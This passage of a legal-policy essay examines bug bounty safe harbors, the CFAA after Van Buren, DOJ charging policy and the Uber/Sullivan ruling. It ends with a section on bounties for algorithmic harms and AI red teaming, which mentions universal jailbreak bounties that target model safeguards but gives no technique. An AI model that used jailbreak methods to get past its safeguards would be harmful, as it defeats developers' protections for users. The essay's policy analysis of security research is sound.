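Better wording might have helped a little. As quoted in the letter, Voatz promised not to "initiate legal action", and it could argue that referring a researcher to the authorities is not legal action. The Justice Department's sample covers complaints to law enforcement, but only about unintentional violations. HackerOne now tells companies that they may not withdraw a safe harbor retroactively or decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they are supposed to consult best practices, but HackerOne names nobody to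 settle the dispute. Removing a company from the platform does little for a researcher who is already in trouble, though it protects the next one.

A researcher can also lose protection by breaking a rule. The signatories, citing Elazari's paper, warn that on a broad reading of the CFAA, failing to follow any part of a policy could make the testing illegal even though the policy authorized it. The Justice Department's promise about accidental violations reduces this danger, and *Van Buren* later reduced it further. Some companies still leave room for legal action in their terms. Capital One, for instance, reserves all its legal rights against researchers who don't comply with its guidelines.

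Companies have good reasons to limit what they authorize. The U.S. Department of Justice urges them to think hard before including data they have a legal duty to protect, and notes that some organizations ban denial-of-service attacks because these disrupt normal operations. These reasons support a narrow technical scope, but they don't justify leaving the legal scope undefined, since a company can fully authorize tests on one website and nothing else. Authorization may also benefit the company. HackerOne argues that it can help distinguish a researcher's access from a reportable data breach under some privacy laws.

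Voatz's brief cited bounty programs as a reason not to narrow the CFAA, which raises a more awkward problem for Elazari. When disclose.io launched, she presented standard terms as an alternative to waiting "(endlessly)" for legal reform. If private terms work well enough, legislators and courts may see less need for reform, and research that companies don't want would still lack legal protection.

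MIT researchers reverse engineered Voatz's app without touching its servers, reported the flaws through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and published their findings in February 2020. Voatz disputed the flaws, though a security firm it had hired, Trail of Bits, confirmed them. Voatz also complained that the work was unauthorized. *Response to Voatz's Supreme Court Amicus Brief* answers that the researchers needed no authorization, because the DMCA exemption covered the work and they had never accessed Voatz's systems. The letter concludes that bounties and disclosure policies "help mitigate, but do not solve" the law's chilling effect. Bugcrowd and HackerOne signed it, although they would gain if bounty programs were the only legal way to test.

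## How have later law and scholarship treated the argument?

Elazari's argument depends on "authorization", a word the CFAA leaves undefined. Since 2019, courts and federal prosecutors have made its meaning somewhat clearer. Researchers now face less legal risk when they break a bug bounty program's rules, but they still depend on the program's permission, and they now need it before they start testing.

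### Van Buren and the gate

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, could log in to a license plate database that his department let officers use only for law enforcement. He ran a search in return for money, and prosecutors charged him with exceeding authorized access. In June 2021 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the case depended on the meaning of the word "so". Under the CFAA, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information that she is "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to cover any condition on the permission, including one in a private contract. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, took it to mean only "by using a computer that one is authorized to access". On her reading, a user who is allowed to open Folder Y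 does not break the law by opening it for a forbidden purpose, but she may break it by opening Folder X, which is closed to her. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry".

In footnote 8 of *Van Buren*, the Court declined to decide whether only technology can limit access, or whether contracts and policies can too. Some scholars had urged a purely technical test, and the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* notes that the Court did not adopt one. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a contract might still count if it limits which information people may reach, rather than why they want it. An employee who plays solitaire despite a business-use-only rule would then be safe from liability, but one who opens a "games" folder that the policy puts off limits might not be. Courts might also treat written rules as context for a mainly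 technical test, or let a company revoke access with a cease-and-desist letter.

A bounty policy contains rules about how researchers may use a system and rules about which parts they may access. Suppose a researcher with an ordinary test account breaks a rule against automated scanning. After *Van Buren*, she probably doesn't face a CFAA claim for that, although the company could still sue for breach of contract. If she enters a billing server that the policy puts off limits, her position is uncertain, because footnote 8 of the decision leaves open whether a written rule alone can make access unauthorized. If she also bypasses the server's login, that question no longer matters, because she has bypassed a technical barrier too.

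Much security testing involves getting past access restrictions, and the owner's permission is then the researcher's main defense under the Act. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, say that people who use public resources, or valid credentials issued to them, do not violate the Act. For anything else, they advise getting the owner's permission and keeping a written copy. They also warn that "public" can be narrower than it sounds. Liability has arisen over a document that anyone with its random-looking web address could open, and over a misconfigured server that accepted commands from strangers.

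A safe harbor is a written permission of the kind they recommend, so good terms are still as valuable after *Van Buren*, even though the decision reduced the harm that bad terms can do. Elazari's worry about EULA bans and scattered rules now applies more to contract claims than to the CFAA, but her complaint about programs that never authorize testing is as strong as before.

The law is less clear when a company grants access only to people who follow its terms, as DJI does. The company could argue that a researcher who broke any rule never had permission to get past the login, which would turn a rule about scanning back into a limit on access. Barrett's reasoning counts against this, since she objected to reading the Act to capture "any circumstance-based limit appearing anywhere". But Van Buren had valid credentials of his own, while the researcher has only the company's conditional grant.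 A company can avoid the problem by drafting terms that keep the authorization in force after minor or accidental breaches.

Later rulings have mostly involved employees. In one, reported in Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm’s Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026), two employees had shared a spreadsheet of passwords, and the Third Circuit found only "workplace-policy infractions". The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in March 2026. That refusal sets no precedent, but the Third Circuit's ruling fits the narrower reading of the Act.

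### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy's definition of such research uses the DMCA exemption's conditions about good-faith purpose, avoiding harm and improving security. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to go ahead against its advice.

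A researcher can qualify under the policy without a bounty program or any other invitation from the company, so program terms matter less to the risk of federal prosecution than they did when Elazari wrote. The department also says that violating an access restriction in terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge. That addresses much of her worst-case scenario for criminal liability, in which a EULA turns an invited test into a federal crime.

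EFF, the digital rights group, called the policy a good start but noted that it does not bind courts, that a later administration can rescind it, and that it does nothing about civil CFAA suits or state anti-hacking laws. Park and Albert add that the department brings few CFAA cases, so it was too early in 2024 to tell whether prosecutors had changed their behavior.

For a bounty hunter, the most important gap in the federal prosecutors' policy is probably that it doesn't cover civil suits, because the company that wrote the terms is also the most likely plaintiff. Federal prosecutors can't waive that company's claims. Their policy also doesn't restrain a California prosecutor who brings charges under section 502(c). A full safe harbor helps with both civil suits and state charges.

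Some courts may count the cost of fixing a flaw toward the $5,000 "loss" that a civil CFAA suit requires. If so, a researcher who reports a serious bug also gives the company the expense it needs to sue her. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court suggested in passing that loss means technological harm, such as corrupted files. In *New law journal article on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, Pfefferkorn (2022) reports that lower courts had followed this suggestion only where their existing precedent already defined loss narrowly. Park and Albert cite a 2024 decision by a federal court in California that limits loss to technical harms, but describe this area of law as still in flux. A researcher who has a clear promise not to sue is much less likely to need courts to settle what counts as loss.

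### Uber and permission after the fact

In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's private account on GitHub, where developers store code. They found keys there to the company's Amazon cloud storage and downloaded the names and driver's license numbers of some 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over a similar breach in 2014. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, and his team tracked down the hackers, paid them $100,000 and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that recast the hack as research under Uber's bug bounty program. The agreement left out that the hackers had downloaded data, and nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach.

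A jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction and of misprision (concealing a known felony). On appeal he argued that there had been no felony to conceal, because the agreement had retroactively authorized the hackers' access. His lawyers wrote in *US v. Sullivan 9th Cir Opening Brief* (2024) that the CFAA "empowers computer owners to decide when and on what terms to authorize access". Elazari's argument also starts from the owner's power to authorize access, but Sullivan's lawyers went much further by claiming that an owner could authorize access that had already happened.

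The Ninth Circuit rejected this in March 2025 and again in an amended opinion that November. McKeown reasoned that "without authorization" modifies the statute's present-tense verb "accesses", so a court assesses authorization "at the moment of access", when the hackers had none.

The same rule can protect researchers. McKeown pointed out in a footnote that if companies could change their terms retroactively, someone who had tested a system with permission could later lose that permission and face a CFAA charge. By that reasoning, Voatz's later change to its safe harbor could not have made the student's earlier testing unauthorized. DJI emailed Kevin Finisterre that its servers were in scope before he spent hours examining the data, so the contract it later offered him could not take that permission away. However, anything he had opened the day before the email remained outside that permission.

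In another footnote, McKeown left open whether a bounty program can authorize researchers in advance, as Elazari's argument requires. This threatens her argument less than it may seem to, because the hackers had no prior permission and the court did not need to rule on the question. In the footnote about retroactive terms, McKeown also assumed that a researcher could have been authorized. Still, defendants in the Ninth Circuit cannot cite *Sullivan* as having settled the point in their favor.

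The decision alarmed industry groups. Dinzeo (2025), in *How a 'one-off' case could upend the CFAA*, reports a warning from the Security Innovation Network that the decision could discourage companies and hackers from disclosing flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe* went further, arguing that researchers who act in good faith may face prosecution if they access a system before getting formal permission. YesWeHack (2025), a bounty platform, attributes the article to Jerry Archer, co-founder of the Cloud Security Alliance, which had filed a brief in the case with the Security Innovation Network.

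Archer writes that bounty and disclosure programs "depend on post-access authorization". That seems wrong for the ordinary case, in which a program with a safe harbor publishes its permission before researchers start testing. His warning better fits people who find a flaw by accident at a company with no program, or who go out of scope and then submit a report the company welcomes. The company can still promise not to sue them, but it can't make a past CFAA violation lawful, so they have to rely on the 2022 policy for protection against federal charges. Their position is uncomfortable, but very different from that of hackers who download 600,000 people's records.

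The ruling has survived every later step in the case. The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear it in November 2025 and added the "moment of access" sentence to its model jury instructions the following month (Ninth Circuit, 2025). Sullivan then petitioned the Supreme Court, but raised only a question about obstruction (SMU, *Petitions and applications docketed on March 16, 2026*, 2026). The Court declined to hear the case on June 29 (Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026). The justices have therefore not considered whether a company can authorize access after the fact.

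*Sullivan* makes bounty terms matter more than Elazari claimed, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. If a company's policy was vague, it can't authorize a researcher's access after she has sent in a good report, so she has to rely on what the company had published or told her when she ran the test. The ruling also limits the idea of private law, because companies can largely decide who may enter their systems, but only in advance.

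### What researchers have added

McKeown's opinion relies on a 2021 law journal article by Jasmine Arooni for its description of bounty programs and does not cite Elazari. Elazari's paper reached the Supreme Court debate over *Van Buren* indirectly, through the open letter about Voatz, which cites it. Park and Albert cite that letter for the broader point that casting doubt on security research undermines the systems that computer crime law is supposed to protect.

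Elazari helped to test her own assumptions in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, a 2023 study she wrote with Omer Akgul, who led it, and six others. In the first survey, 56 hunters listed what mattered to them about bug bounties, which produced 54 factors. In a second survey, 159 hunters rated the importance of these factors, and the team then interviewed 24 hunters. The main benefits were rewards and the chance to learn. Scope was the factor that most distinguished one program from another. The worst problems were about communication, such as companies that didn't respond or that disputed a report.

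These results fit poorly with parts of Elazari's account. In 2018 she described hackers as trading vulnerabilities for money and reputation, but reputation was among the least important motives in the study. Poor communication also bothered hunters more than legal risk did, which is consistent with the 2015 government survey of researchers.

But everyone in the study was already hunting bugs, so the sample excluded people who had stayed away because they feared a lawsuit. Legal risk matters most to those people, and the Center for Democracy & Technology's 2018 interviews are better evidence about them. The study is good evidence about what would improve the programs for current hunters, though weak on how many more people would take part if the terms were better.

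Other critics of bounty contracts are less concerned with lawsuits. In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens treat bounty hunting as insecure gig work, in which companies draw on a worldwide pool of hackers without giving them the job security of regular staff. Standard safe harbor language would do little about this, since a hunter with full legal protection can still spend a week on a flaw and earn nothing if someone else reports it first. Elazari's call for hackers to unite and negotiate addresses this insecurity more directly than her model clauses do.

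A safe harbor also doesn't solve the problem of confidentiality. Under an older compromise, researchers kept a flaw secret for a limited time while the vendor tried to fix it. Schneier on Security's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025) discusses how paid bounties and platforms have changed that arrangement. The post features a talk by Kendra Albert, co-author of the guide to legal risks, who argues that disclosure agreements can silence researchers while companies leave flaws unfixed. A program could adopt every authorization clause Elazari proposed and still forbid researchers to publish. Finisterre objected to DJI's contract partly because of such a restriction.

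### From security flaws to AI flaws

Elazari extended her argument to algorithms while still working on the original paper. In a May 2018 article for the technology site Motherboard, *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*, she proposed that companies reward outsiders who find bias and other harmful behavior in their algorithms, much as they already reward people who find security flaws.

Researchers who test websites for discrimination face a similar legal difficulty. To check whether a hiring site treats women and men differently, a researcher might create fictional profiles that are identical except for gender, but the site's terms may forbid fake accounts. The Department of Justice now says that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough by itself for a CFAA charge. The site could still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, so an explicit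 invitation from the company would help.

Twitter tried the idea in August 2021, offering prizes of up to $3,500 to people who could show harms caused by an algorithm it had used to crop images. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, found that the algorithm favored faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Twitter had to publish a scoring guide for harms because there was no accepted definition of a "bug" to rely on. A researcher who can read another user's messages has clearly found a security flaw, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a skewed result is a defect and how bad it is.

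The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI, took up the proposal in a 2022 report by Josh Kenway, Camille François and colleagues, *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* The report draws lessons from security bounties about how to find, disclose and redress algorithmic harms. It presents bounties as promising, but not as a replacement for other forms of accountability. That limit is sensible because a company that runs a bounty also chooses which of its systems people may examine.

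Elazari is also one of 34 co-authors on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on general-purpose AI led by Shayne Longpre. It makes three recommendations. Researchers should report flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules of engagement. AI companies should run disclosure programs with a broad scope and a legal safe harbor. The field should build a way to pass reports on to everyone affected, since a trick that defeats one company's model may work on others. The second recommendation is close to what Elazari asked of ordinary software companies in 2018. The third goes beyond her earlier work on vendors, where the main worry was that passing on a report might expose the researcher.

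Researchers usually test a commercial AI model through an account, and a promise not to sue doesn't stop the company from closing that account if their prompts look like abuse. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and other colleagues therefore proposed a technical safe harbor, which would protect good-faith researchers from losing their accounts, alongside a legal one. In October 2024, the Copyright Office turned down a DMCA exemption for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI, largely because the obstacles came from the companies' control over their platforms and not from the ban on circumvention. That control makes a company's terms even more important in AI research than in ordinary security research.

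AI developers have opened some testing to outsiders, often on narrow terms. OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with the content of the model's answers when it began in April 2023. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past a model's safeguards across many questions. OpenAI's program, which focused on biological risks, required accepted testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. There are good reasons to keep a working method for extracting dangerous biological information secret, but a researcher who wants to publish evidence of bias in the same model needs different terms.

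HackerOne's 2026 safe harbor for AI research gives companies standard wording for work that an ordinary security policy may not clearly cover, but it protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.
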